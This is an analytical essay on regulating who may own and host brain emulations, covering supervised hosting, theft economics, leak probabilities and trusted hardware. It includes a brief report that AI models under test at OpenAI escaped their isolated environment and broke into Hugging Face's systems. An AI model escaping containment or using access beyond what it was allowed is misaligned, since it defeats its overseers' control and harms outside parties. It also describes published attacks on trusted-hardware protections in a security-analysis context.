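Under supervised hosting, a licensed host keeps the emulation on its own machines. A researcher sends in a stimulus or a task and gets back measurements, but never receives a snapshot. When the project ends, the host closes the account and has no copy to recover from the researcher. The law could bar users from owning an emulation without barring them from research, which removes one of the main drawbacks of a strict ownership rule.

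UK Biobank, a British charity that gives scientists access to volunteers' health data, has had to move to this system from a looser one. From 2012, it let approved researchers download data without names or other direct identifiers, on condition that they deleted the data when their project ended. It opened an online platform for analysis in 2020 and, with a few exceptions, made researchers use it from the middle of 2024. The platform restricted downloads of participants' records, but researchers could still take out their results, and nobody checked whether these included participants' records.

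In April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. The charity found three listings, all connected with approved projects at Chinese hospitals (UK Biobank, 2026). In at least two cases, a person who wasn't registered on the project had got in through a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. The charity believes that the people involved altered the data before exporting it and that nobody bought any, but admits that it had little opportunity to verify the facts independently.

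This is a serious problem for a rule that chooses owners by their incentives. The hospitals had a lot to lose and, as far as anyone knows, nothing to gain from the sale, but their junior researchers were tempted by it. A regulator could correctly classify a hospital as a low-incentive user and still give access to someone there who badly needs money.

UK Biobank closed the platform and will reopen it only when it can check everything that researchers take out, at first by hand. It expects to have an automated system early in 2027, and says the same thing should then no longer be possible. That may be optimistic, since people can try to disguise data from the checker too. A host of emulations might find checking easier, because a snapshot of a human brain would presumably be far larger than a table of health records and harder to hide among ordinary results, though a snapshot of a fly's brain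 would be much smaller.

Researchers still have the older downloads. UK Biobank now plans to have researchers confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, and to audit some of them. A government that let laboratories keep emulations for a few years before switching to supervised hosting would have the same problem, so if it wants supervised hosting, it should require it from the first emulation.

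Hosting doesn't stop a user from tormenting an emulation through its inputs, so the host has to monitor what users do as well as what they take away. It also leaves the emulation dependent on the host. Licensing four or five independent hosts and giving human emulations the right to move between them would reduce that dependence while adding only a few places from which a copy could leak.

### Open ownership with inspection

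The loosest option lets anybody own an emulation and relies on inspectors to find abuse. This gives up the ownership rule, but a government might choose it if it can't tell which owners have weak incentives. Bostrom and Shulman think that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse.

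The Select Agent Program inspects each of its 230 registered organizations somewhat less than once a year on average. Human inspectors could not visit millions of homes that often. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector, a mind with full access to the owner's computer that reports whether a crime is taking place and then forgets everything else. Its source code could be public so that owners could check that it wasn't spying on them. If the inspector were conscious, it would need protection too.

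Rewinding makes any such inspection harder. An owner could abuse an emulation for a year and, when the inspector was due, restore it from a snapshot taken before the abuse began. The restored emulation would truthfully say that nobody had hurt it. The inspector would need a record of everything the computer had run, kept on hardware the owner couldn't alter. Even then, the inspector could check only the computers they knew about.

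### Where the comparisons fail

In 2024 the Select Agent Program received no reports of theft and nine reports of losses, which the laboratories had noticed because their stock didn't match their records. One laboratory found the missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as failing to note that someone had used up a sample. There were also 273 releases (spills, needle pricks and other failures of containment), none of which made anybody ill. Of these, 190 happened at places that weren't on the register, such as ordinary clinical laboratories.

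That is a good record, but the method behind it wouldn't work for emulations. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can be "tantamount to kidnapping", but a thief who copies an emulation leaves the original in place. The stock would still match the records, so inspectors could find nothing wrong while stolen copies spread around the world.

Of the three, microbes are the most like emulations, because they multiply. Somebody could take a trace from a vial and grow more elsewhere, and a count of the vials might never show it. So the absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence than it looks. The stronger evidence is that the programme knows of no illness among the general public from work in its laboratories since it began in 2003. If someone released a stolen microbe, people or animals would probably fall ill, and doctors or vets would investigate. But an emulation can suffer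 on a private computer without anybody outside noticing.

Tiger ownership is much easier to police than ownership of emulations. An owner would miss a stolen tiger the same day, and the thief would have only one animal, which he would have to feed and hide. Recovering the tiger would end the harm, but recovering a stolen emulation helps only that copy, and the thief may have made a thousand others. Even with big cats, Americans couldn't agree on how many were in their country, so a register of emulations would probably provide very little information about unregistered ones. Stolen drugs are also different because people use them up, while a thief can go on abusing the same emulation for as long as he has a computer.

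The schemes for microbes and drugs also exist to protect the public from the material. Their inspectors don't assess welfare, so even a perfect record would not show whether licences prevent cruelty. The evidence on big cats is more relevant but disputed. A lawyer at the PETA Foundation told Undark that the Act had worked as intended, while the president of the Feline Conservation Foundation said that the interim rules made good care impossible in many situations.

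A laboratory that leaves the Select Agent Program must document that it has destroyed its stock or transferred it to another registered organization. Destroying an emulation might amount to killing it, so the law would presumably have to require transfer. But sending a file to a new owner leaves a copy with the old owner, who would have to delete it and could never prove that no other copies remained.

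## How restriction changes the reward for theft

How hard people would try to get a stray copy depends partly on what they could earn from it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that well-meant labour laws could make stolen emulations more valuable, and his reasoning also applies to some limits on ownership.

### Hanson's argument from Russian serfdom

*Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, starts from the economist Paul Krugman's 2006 account of serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land and made them work for him. According to Krugman, Russian serfdom arose mainly in the 16th century, after gunpowder had made the steppe nomads less dangerous and opened the rich lands of Ukraine to settlement. Land became plentiful and workers scarce. Competition among landowners would have pushed up wages, so the ruling class tried to stop peasants from moving. In Europe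 around 1300, by contrast, serfdom had withered away because a free worker's wage was barely more than the cost of keeping a serf.

Hanson observes that people worry that emulations might be enslaved, or might earn barely enough to subsist, which for an emulation mostly means covering the cost of hardware and electricity. The usual proposals for preventing subsistence wages are minimum wages and limits on how many copies emulations may make of themselves, but Hanson thinks both would make the enslavement problem worse. If it cost $10 a year to create an emulation and the market wage were $100 a year, many people would be tempted to copy emulations against their will onto secret computers and torture them into working.

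To find these hidden copies, the authorities might have to keep inspecting every object that could contain a computer. Hanson would rather let wages fall to near subsistence, where nobody would gain much from a slave. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that the further a minimum wage rose above the natural wage, the more eagerly business people would evade it, even with hidden copies of themselves. Hanson (1994) also warned in *If Uploads Come First* that an emulation that loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies.

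### How good the historical evidence is

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, set out the economics of serfdom more fully. In his model, an owner will free his slaves only if the extra output of a free worker over a slave is worth more than the extra cost, which is the free wage minus the slave's keep. As population grows and free wages fall towards subsistence, the extra cost disappears, and slaves "become free provided they stay poor".

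Domar admitted that his theory couldn't explain what happened in England after the Black Death of 1348. The plague killed so many people that labour became scarce, yet serfdom didn't return. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show why scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing them to work hard. But it may also raise what workers could earn elsewhere, for example in a town, and in the model employers use less coercion when workers have better alternatives. Coercion increases only if the effect on prices is larger.

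Two studies of places where the law let employers coerce workers support Domar. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) compares serf villages in Bohemia in 1757, all under the same institutions. It finds that landlords extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker, though the effect was modest. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) studies Britain, where breaking an employment contract was a crime until 1875. It finds that prosecutions of workers rose when demand increased in the textile, iron and coal industries.

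A stolen emulation on a hidden computer is worse off than any of these workers because it can't leave. High wages elsewhere don't help it, so scarcity can only make it more valuable to the thief. The Black Death is therefore a poor objection to Hanson's claim about hidden copies. The objection is stronger for lawful emulations that can change hosts, since scarcity might improve their position, as it seems to have done for English peasants.

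### When a limit on ownership makes theft pay

Hanson was writing about wage floors and limits on reproduction, not about who may own emulations. An ownership limit has the same effect if it makes emulation labour so scarce that employers will pay much more for it than it costs to run another copy.

The reward for theft depends less on the number of lawful owners than on what they may do with their emulations. If ten licensed hosts could run as many willing copies as their customers wanted, competition would push the price of the work down towards the running cost. A single host might keep the price high by running fewer copies. If ownership were limited to a closed list of custodians who may not hire out their emulations, customers could not lawfully buy emulation labour at all. The ban on hiring out would give custodians less reason to abuse their emulations, but it would also increase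 what a thief could earn from a stolen copy.

Choosing low-incentive owners tends to have this effect even without a ban on hiring out. A university or a sanctuary has little reason to hire out 10,000 emulated accountants, and the rule is most likely to exclude the firms that would like to.

Other kinds of labour could keep the price down, though. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so employers will have no cheap alternative. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects human-level AI to arrive before emulations, and it is probably right. If an AI system can do an accountant's work for $12 a year, nobody will pay $100 for the same work from a stolen emulation of an accountant, however few people are allowed to own emulations. This is the best reason to think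 that ownership limits would do little to encourage theft for labour.

Emulated animals don't earn wages, but a drug company might pay well for a year of experiments on an emulated mouse. A rule that barred companies from using such mice would raise the price of a stolen one. Supervised hosting would lower the price again, at least for companies whose experiments the host was willing to run.

### The thief's sums

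Suppose a thief runs *n* copies of a stolen emulation. Each does work worth *w* dollars a year and costs *r* dollars a year to run. The thief's yearly gain is

*n*(*w* − *r*).

With 10,000 copies and Hanson's figures of $100 and $10, the gain is 10,000 × $90 = $900,000. If the value of the work falls from $100 to $12, the gain falls to 10,000 × $2 = $20,000.

The thief has to weigh this against the cost of the theft and the risk of punishment. Suppose it costs $100,000 to break in and set up somewhere to hide the copies, and the expected punishment is $50,000, as it was for the owner considering abuse, for a total of $150,000. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the price of labour.

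| Value of a copy's work per year | Yearly gain from 10,000 copies | Copies needed to cover $150,000 in a year | Yearly cost of running that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900,000 | 1,667 | $16,670 |
| $40 | $300,000 | 5,000 | $50,000 |
| $12 | $20,000 | 75,000 | $750,000 |

The thief with 10,000 copies comes out $750,000 ahead in the first year at $100, but loses $130,000 at $12. To profit at $12, the thief would need either a much bigger operation or more time. A bigger operation is presumably harder to hide, since its computers would cost $750,000 a year to run instead of $17,000. With more time, the thief would cover the $150,000 after eight years at $20,000 a year, provided the chance of getting caught didn't rise.

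The $40 row shows the highest wage that fits Hanson's forecast of "near subsistence" wages in a free market. In *The Age of Em*, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, and says that wages this low would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. But with a running cost of $10, the wage could be as high as $40, and the thief would still clear $150,000 in the first year. In this example, wages would have to fall below $25 before the theft became unprofitable.

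The thief's gain depends on the market price of the work. A government that wanted emulations to live comfortably could therefore leave that price low and supplement their earnings with grants from general taxation. It would have to limit the grants, or emulations would have a reason to copy themselves to collect more. A tax on copies, which Hanson suggested in 1994 as a better policy than forbidding them, would increase the reward for theft. Lawful hosts would pass some of the tax on to their customers, and the thief, who doesn't pay it, could charge more.

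The formula also assumes that stolen copies work as well as free ones and need no supervision. If a stolen copy produces only a fraction *q* of a free worker's output, and supervising it costs *k* a year, the gain becomes

*n*(*qw* − *r* − *k*).

Before supervision is counted, a thief profits only from copies that produce more than 83% of a free worker's output when the work is worth $12, but from any copy that produces more than 10% when it is worth $100. Supervision can also wipe out the profit when wages are low. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery*, another Overcoming Bias post, pointed out that if emulations earned only 0.1% more than subsistence, monitoring that cost another 0.1% would use up the whole surplus. So the efficiency of forced labour matters a great deal when wages are low, but hardly at all when they are high.

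### Whether stolen copies would work well

Hanson has argued about this at length with Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, who made the prediction that most emulations would effectively be slaves. Caplan doesn't think low wages would prevent it. In his view, people will decide which brains to copy and will choose docile ones, which are more profitable because the owner needn't spend anything on frightening them into obedience. (Caplan also doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as a good outcome for humans and no loss to anyone else.)

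Caplan thinks the main selfish reason to treat slaves well is that owners can't tell how much each one can do. An owner who threatens to kill every slave whose output is below the 90th percentile has to kill nine out of ten. An owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies of the same mind, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, then punish any later copy that did worse. A thief with a snapshot could run the same test.

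Hanson replies that coerced workers are seldom the most productive. Total control backed by pain suited galley rowing and cotton picking. Slaves with complicated jobs usually had some discretion and kept part of what they earned, because their owners needed their attention and judgement. Hanson expects most emulations to have complicated jobs, and he thinks ordinary debt would motivate them in those jobs about as well as slavery would.

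Caplan objected, in an exchange on Econlib, that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked in fear of death, and built the bomb quickly. He accepts that prisoners in Soviet and Nazi labour camps produced little, but says the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied, citing Solzhenitsyn, that the scientists who were actually prisoners achieved rather little, and that the productive ones had as much freedom and status as anyone outside the ruling party could have. Both sides offer only anecdotes about skilled work under threat, and nobody has evidence about workers whose every thought can be inspected.

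Another of Hanson's arguments doesn't apply to stolen copies. *Imagine A Mars Boom*, on Overcoming Bias, compares the first emulations to a thousand outstanding workers who must volunteer for a one-way trip to Mars. Some people on Earth regard Martians as aliens with no moral claims, but the best workers wouldn't go if they expected slavery, so the companies have to treat them well. This is a good reason to expect decent treatment for the first lawful emulations, whose originals would die in the scanner. But a thief, as a commenter noted, doesn't need volunteers, and can take a copy of someone who volunteered for something else.

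The thief may not need threats either. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in his emulation economy, usually in virtual offices, starting in the morning and ending or retiring when the job is done. A thief could restart a stolen copy every day from a snapshot taken when the emulation was looking forward to an ordinary day's work. The copy wouldn't know about the theft, so it would work as well as a free one, and the thief could delete it in the evening. This would fail for jobs that last for months or require contact with people the emulation knows. But for a day of translation or accounting, *q* could be close to 1 and *k* close to zero, and then only low wages could make the theft unprofitable.

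### Thefts that have nothing to do with wages

Low wages might not end torment, even where it is used to raise output. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that if the threat of torture makes emulations work harder, those who accept it will outcompete those who refuse, even without slavery. Thin margins could increase the pressure to use torment. Suppose it raises output by 10% and each copy costs $10. The profit on a copy whose work was worth $100 rises 11%, from $90 to $100. On a copy whose work was worth $12, it rises 60%, from $2.00 to $3.20. The extra money is much less, but a host with many competitors may not survive without it. Another commenter thought that a host who deletes an emulation for refusing to work is treating it as a slave, whatever its wage.

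Much cruelty isn't meant to raise output. Hanson read a collection of advice that slave owners in the American South wrote for one another, and he concludes in Overcoming Bias' *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* that most threats of pain there were not aimed at getting more work. Owners mostly used beatings to enforce rules about things like sleep, clothes, marriage and travel, and some overseers, with nobody to check them, beat and raped slaves as they pleased. One book of owners' writings is thin evidence about how they behaved, but it is evidence against treating abuse as simply a way to raise output.

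A thief who wants to torment an emulation for pleasure needs only one copy and, on Hanson's figures, $10 a year, so the market price of emulated work such as accountancy doesn't affect that motive. Hanson told io9 that someone might also torture a stolen copy to extract secrets, and that a believable threat to do so could give a blackmailer great power. One copy of a finance minister could be worth millions for what it knows, even if emulations earned no more than their running costs.

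The ownership rule creates another source of demand for stolen copies, one that cheap labour wouldn't remove. It excludes people because they have a lot to gain from abuse, and for the same reason they would pay the most for a stolen copy. If anyone could own an emulation, they would buy one legally. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, trade makes slaves worse off because it moves them to more productive employers, who coerce them harder. The price of a stolen copy might soon collapse, since every buyer could make more copies and sell them, but by then many more people would have the emulation.

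Hanson's remedy should therefore deter pirates who want to sell ordinary work, provided wages fall very close to the cost of running an emulation. It would do almost nothing about sadists, spies and blackmailers, or about experimenters whom no lawful host would serve. A government that restricts ownership can avoid adding to the first group by letting licensed hosts supply as much willing labour as customers want. To stop the others, it would have to make emulations harder to steal or stolen copies harder to use.

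## How copies could be stolen or taken over

A thief could get an emulation by copying a backup or a computer's memory, by bribing or tricking a member of staff, or by breaking in through a supplier or the host. A hacker could also leave the emulation where it is and take control of the machine running it. The ownership rule gives little protection against any of these, and a takeover in particular can defeat the rule without technically breaking it.

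### Backups and memory

Stored scans and snapshots are probably the easiest to steal unnoticed, because nobody is using them and a careful owner keeps several in different buildings in case of fire. A scan is worth less to a thief than a snapshot, because somebody would still have to build a working model from it. But laboratories may hold scans for years before anyone can run them, and may guard them no better than other research data. A law about who may own or run an emulation would not apply to these scans unless it also covered storage.

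A running copy is exposed in another way. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, observed that companies often encrypt data while sending it but leave it unencrypted while their cloud servers process it. Engineers could build computers that kept everything encrypted, he said, but nobody did, because such systems are less convenient to work with. On an ordinary machine, then, anyone who can read the memory can copy the emulation as it is at that moment. (Trusted hardware, a tamper-resistant chip that keeps secrets even from the computer's operator, is meant to prevent this.)

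The size of a human emulation might slow a thief down. If a snapshot takes up 1,000 terabytes and the thief can send out one gigabit per second without attracting attention, the transfer would take 93 days, which gives the holder a fair chance of noticing. Compression could shorten the transfer. Attackers who don't mind laborious decompression could shrink the files of a large language model 16 to 100 times with little loss. The same ratios would cut the 93 days to between 22 hours and six days, but nobody knows whether a brain emulation would compress as well. An emulated fly would take far less time to send even uncompressed, and a technician could carry either emulation out on disks.

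### Staff, suppliers and hosts

Staff may be tempted to steal even when their employer isn't, as happened with UK Biobank's data. An employee can make money by selling a copy without abusing it themselves, so a technician at a sanctuary might sell an emulated mouse that the sanctuary would never mistreat.

Suppliers are harder still for a regulator to assess, because they may never apply for a licence. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic let only selected companies test its model Claude Mythos, a restriction similar to the ownership rule. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, a group of outsiders got in by guessing the model's online location. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's other models exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data. One of them also had access through contract work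 evaluating Anthropic's models. The outsiders used the model but did not copy it.

A host could take over a copy without breaking in, since it already controls the machine the copy runs on. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, raises the worry that a person's mind might run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have that person's interests at heart. It adds that this might trouble people more if they believe the emulation would really be them. The ownership rule would have to cover hosts as well to reduce this risk.

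Even an honest host may lose control of its servers to other customers. Eliad Kimhy, a researcher at the security company Acronis, describes renting servers in data centres built for AI chips and using them to reach systems that should be closed to customers, including shared storage, the internal network and the server's own management controller. Some data centres had also left such controllers exposed to the internet, giving access to the power switch, the boot settings and the process for updating the machine's built-in software. Someone who rented a server in the same data centre as an emulation could therefore gain control over it.

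### Takeover in place

Suppose a sanctuary owns ten emulated mice, and a hacker gets an administrator's password. At night the hacker takes a snapshot of each mouse, runs painful experiments for a drug company until morning, and then restores the snapshots, so the mice don't remember the experiments. The sanctuary still has the ten mice listed in its register, and the hacker takes only a small table of results.

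The hacker now has the power over emulations that the ownership rule was supposed to keep away from people who would profit from misusing it. Legally, nobody has evaded the rule, because the sanctuary is still the owner and still has little to gain from abuse. In the earlier model, the *b* that matters is the gain to whoever controls the machine, so a regulator could measure the owner's *b* perfectly and still know nothing about the hacker's.

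Checks on outgoing data are the main strength of supervised hosting, but they don't help much when a hacker only wants a secret. A secret held by the emulation of a finance minister, for example, may fit in one line of text.

Takeover has two limits that theft doesn't. The hacker can run only as many copies as the host's computers allow, and the owner can end the abuse by shutting the hacker out, whereas an owner can't recall a stolen copy. But a hacker who has taken over a machine is also well placed to steal copies from it, and may do so if they see signs that they've been discovered. Restoring an abused emulation from a snapshot also wouldn't undo any suffering the abuse had caused.

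### The arithmetic of a single leak

One stolen snapshot is enough to supply any number of buyers, so the chance that matters most is the chance of at least one theft. Suppose there are *N* holders and each has the same chance *q* of losing a copy in any year. If every holder's risk in every year is independent of the others, the chance that nobody loses a copy in *T* years is (1 − *q*)^(*NT*). The chance of at least one theft is therefore

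1 − (1 − *q*)^(*NT*).

The table gives the result for ten years.

| Holders | If *q* is 1% | If *q* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 39% | 5% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |
| 500 | Practically 100% | 99% |

If each of 50 holders loses a copy to theft about once in a hundred years, at least one theft within ten years is almost certain. Cutting the number of holders to five reduces the risk about as much as making each of the 50 ten times safer. Even with few holders, the risk grows over time. Five holders, each with a yearly risk of 0.1%, have a 5% chance of at least one theft in ten years and a 39% chance in a century.

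The holders' risks probably wouldn't be independent, since many holders would buy the same software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists common-mode failures, in which one fault affects many systems at once, as a characteristic of the internet. In the extreme case, a shared flaw is the only way in, and all the holders are breached together. Fifty holders with a 1% annual risk are then no more likely to suffer a theft than one holder is, so the chance of a theft within ten years drops from 99% to 10%. But if each holder has different emulations, a single breach of this kind would expose all of them.

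The formula also assumes that every holder is equally careful. Suppose 49 of the 50 holders each have a 0.1% risk of theft per year, but the last has a risk of 10%. The chance of at least one theft in ten years rises from 39% to 79%. The ownership rule could easily allow such a holder. A small sanctuary with no security staff would pass a test of incentives more easily than a drug company, but would be much easier to rob. A regulator would have to test security separately, and some of the owners with the least reason to abuse copies would fail.

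*q* also might not stay the same if the number of holders fell. If a government cut the list from 50 to five, thieves who had been trying all 50 could concentrate on the remaining five. With the same number of attempts and the same defences, the total risk might hardly change. The better argument for a short list is that the government could spend ten times as much on guarding each holder and inspect them all properly.

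### If attackers always win

How low *q* could go depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. This contest is central to Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, which asks whether emulation could cause a global catastrophe and what policy might do about it. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if people can enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilize relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

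Computing time matters so much because emulations can turn it directly into more copies of themselves. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that even a billionaire today needs good managers to turn money into power, but an emulation with a thousand times the resources could make a thousand times as many copies, all with a common goal. If property is secure, a group of emulations has to buy or build its computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If it isn't, the group can break into a rival's computers, erase the emulations there and run its own copies, which can then help with the next attack. Eckersley also thought that groups with reason to fear each other might attack first, and that the fighting could escalate unexpectedly.

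Whether Eckersley and Sandberg are right to favour openness also depends on whether computers can be kept secure. If they can, open technology would probably stop a small group from monopolizing emulation, a worry that Eckersley raised about private AI development in 2015. Outsiders could also find flaws in published code. But if thieves can steal whatever they like, publishing the code gives them the software to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that computers can be made secure. They favour publishing research and source code, but publishing an emulation's snapshot would be different because it would give away what the ownership rule protects.

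They also think the order of discoveries matters. Emulation appears safer if it arrives early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They believe, less firmly, that it may also be safer for scientists to scan brains before fully understanding them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A larger starting population might help keep any one group from dominating. But if it were spread over more holders, it would also increase *N* and the chance of an early theft, which could harm the emulations.

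One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science fiction project's forum. The person who started the thread thought the danger might be worse if AI arrived before brain emulation, because a highly competent AI would probably find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulated human. This is a forum post, not research, but AI now looks likely to arrive first.

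In the attackers' world the ownership rule is almost pointless, because emulations end up with whoever hacks best. The rule may also fail in the defenders' world, because property in computing time can be secure enough for political stability even if some of it is stolen. Suppose the computing time available for emulations can run ten million copies, and thieves control 1% of it. No government would fall, but criminals would have 100,000 emulations.

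Something like this is already true of ordinary computing. Criminals take over other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency so regularly that security firms keep a standard entry for it. Y-Security's *T1496.001 Compute Hijacking* cites a 2020 report about a worm that also stole login details for Amazon's cloud. Cloud companies have stayed in business, and their customers still get nearly all the computing they pay for. That is good enough protection for property, but a person whose emulation was on one of the hijacked machines would probably not find it good enough.

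### What has happened to other well-guarded data

No one has yet had a human emulation that could be stolen, so the best evidence on *q* comes from other valuable data. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations*, published in Dragonsphere Report, a newsletter by someone who wants to prevent simulated hells, starts by tentatively assuming that the mathematical principles for securing other computation will also apply to emulations. This is reasonable because a computer handles a snapshot much like any other file. Other data is a weaker guide to what happens after a theft.

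In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had lost. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The group released it in April 2017, and in May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

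The NSA was a single holder with strong reasons to keep the tools secret and far more expertise than a university or an animal sanctuary. It still lost them, and within a month of publication they had reached people it would never have chosen. Hacking tools are easier to lose than an emulated brain would be, because they are small and using them means sending them onto other people's networks. But Microsoft could make EternalBlue useless by repairing the flaw it exploited, and had issued the repair two months before WannaCry, though many people hadn't installed it. No equivalent repair would make a stolen mind useless to the thief.

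IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* quotes a suggestion that the nearest thing to an uploaded mind today is money, which we also store electronically and trust institutions to keep safe. In late October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) gives the company's account. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while installing an AI coding tool. Binance caught it and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned a lot about its developers. By September they had approached another engineer with a fake job offer. At the second interview they had the engineer download an assignment containing malicious code, which the company's security software didn't detect.

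The hackers moved from that one device to two others by 20 October, and reached the wallet tools by 29 October. They then made Binance's signing service approve the first transfers, worth almost $400 million. Because they used the company's own systems, this was closer to a takeover than to the theft of a file. Binance noticed the transfers, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while it investigated. It had no procedure for cutting off access and lost time inventing one. A company hosting emulations could at least prepare such a procedure and rehearse it.

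Binance also told Greig that it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026. If it faced 58 in all and one succeeded, its defences worked about 98% of the time, but a holder facing 58 attempts a year would need to cut each attempt's chance of success to about one in 5,800 to get *q* down to 1%. Few emulations would be worth $6.3 billion to a thief, so most holders would presumably attract fewer and weaker attacks, but a finance minister's emulation might attract attacks of this quality.

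Binance recovered from its theft in a way that the owner of a stolen emulation could not. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the exchange replaced the missing coins from its reserves and reopened within days. Anyone can follow coins on a public ledger, so investigators could trace the money and have about $3 billion frozen. Even so, a former deputy director at the FBI thought that about half of the total had moved so many times that recovering more would be incredibly difficult. A stolen emulation would leave no public trail, and replacing it with another copy would not help the one the thief has.

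The thieves may not have kept the money, either. A researcher who tracks North Korean cybercrime told Greig that the group the FBI blames usually hands what it steals to Chinese money launderers at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. North Korea denies any part in the theft. A gang that stole emulations could likewise sell them to whoever paid most, even if it had no interest in tormenting anybody itself.

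The closest comparison may be the weights of AI models, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Like a snapshot, they are a large and valuable file that is useful only on a working computer. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, studied how developers could protect weights from attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. It identified dozens of methods of attack, from simple trickery to a military takeover of the building. No animal sanctuary and few companies could resist a military takeover. To protect copies from states, a rule would probably have to limit them to holders with a state's protection, but as Bostrom and Shulman point out, states may lack sympathy for the minds in their care.

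That study was mostly about human attackers, but by 2026 AI models were also breaking into computer systems. In July OpenAI admitted that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the AI agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which model. AI also helped the defenders, though after the break-in. Readers' comments on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) quote its explanation that it analysed the attack with another AI model on its own machines, so that none of the attackers' data left the company.

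An attacker of this kind is a problem for any rule based on motives. OpenAI had no wish to rob Hugging Face, so a regulator who examined its incentives would have found nothing to worry about. Automated attackers could also try every licensed holder in the same weekend, so the holders' risks would rise together. If they multiplied *q* by ten, five holders that had each cut their yearly risk to 0.1% would be back at 1%, and the chance of a theft within ten years would rise from 5% to 39%.

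## Technical protection for a running copy

If the owner encrypts a backup and keeps the key somewhere else, a thief who copies the file can't use it. But running an emulation means calculating with its state many times a second, and ordinary software can't do that on encrypted data. The host has to decrypt the emulation first, which leaves it exposed in the machine's memory.

Three techniques could protect an emulation while it runs. Trusted hardware decrypts the emulation only inside a chip that the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can work out what is inside. If any of these worked well and cheaply, it would matter much less who got hold of a copy.

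### Trusted hardware

Cloud companies already rent out machines with trusted hardware, a service known as confidential computing. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the chip encrypts its memory with keys that the host's own software never has, and it detects tampering. Through a process called attestation, it also signs a report of the software loaded at launch, so that a remote user can check what the machine is running before sending it any secrets.

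Attestation could do a lot to prevent theft. An owner could keep every snapshot encrypted and send the key only to machines that prove they are running approved software, such as software that doesn't let the operator edit the emulation's memories. A thief who copied the snapshot would then be unable to decrypt it, and a hacker with the host's administrator password couldn't read the emulation either.

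This protection slows computation only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed when running language models on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid lost only 1–3% with the right settings, but 30–40% with the wrong ones. Training a model on eight chips at once was 10–13% slower because the chips had to encrypt what they sent one another, though they still calculated at full speed.

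A human emulation might do worse than the training run. Asad and Grunseid tested a single machine, but an emulation would probably be spread over thousands of chips in many machines (the Fudan simulation used 14,000), and its neurons would signal to one another constantly. Asad and Grunseid work at a firm called Confidential.ai, and they measured only the protection's overhead, not whether it withstands attacks.

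It often doesn't hold against somebody who can touch the machine. Researchers published three such attacks in the autumn of 2025:

- WireTap broke the attestation of Intel's SGX, one of the main systems, with second-hand parts costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.
- Battering RAM extracted sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers with a module that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, warns that a data centre's maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.
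- TEE.fail also cost less than $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that they took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They could then run programs with no protection at all and still pass Nvidia's check.

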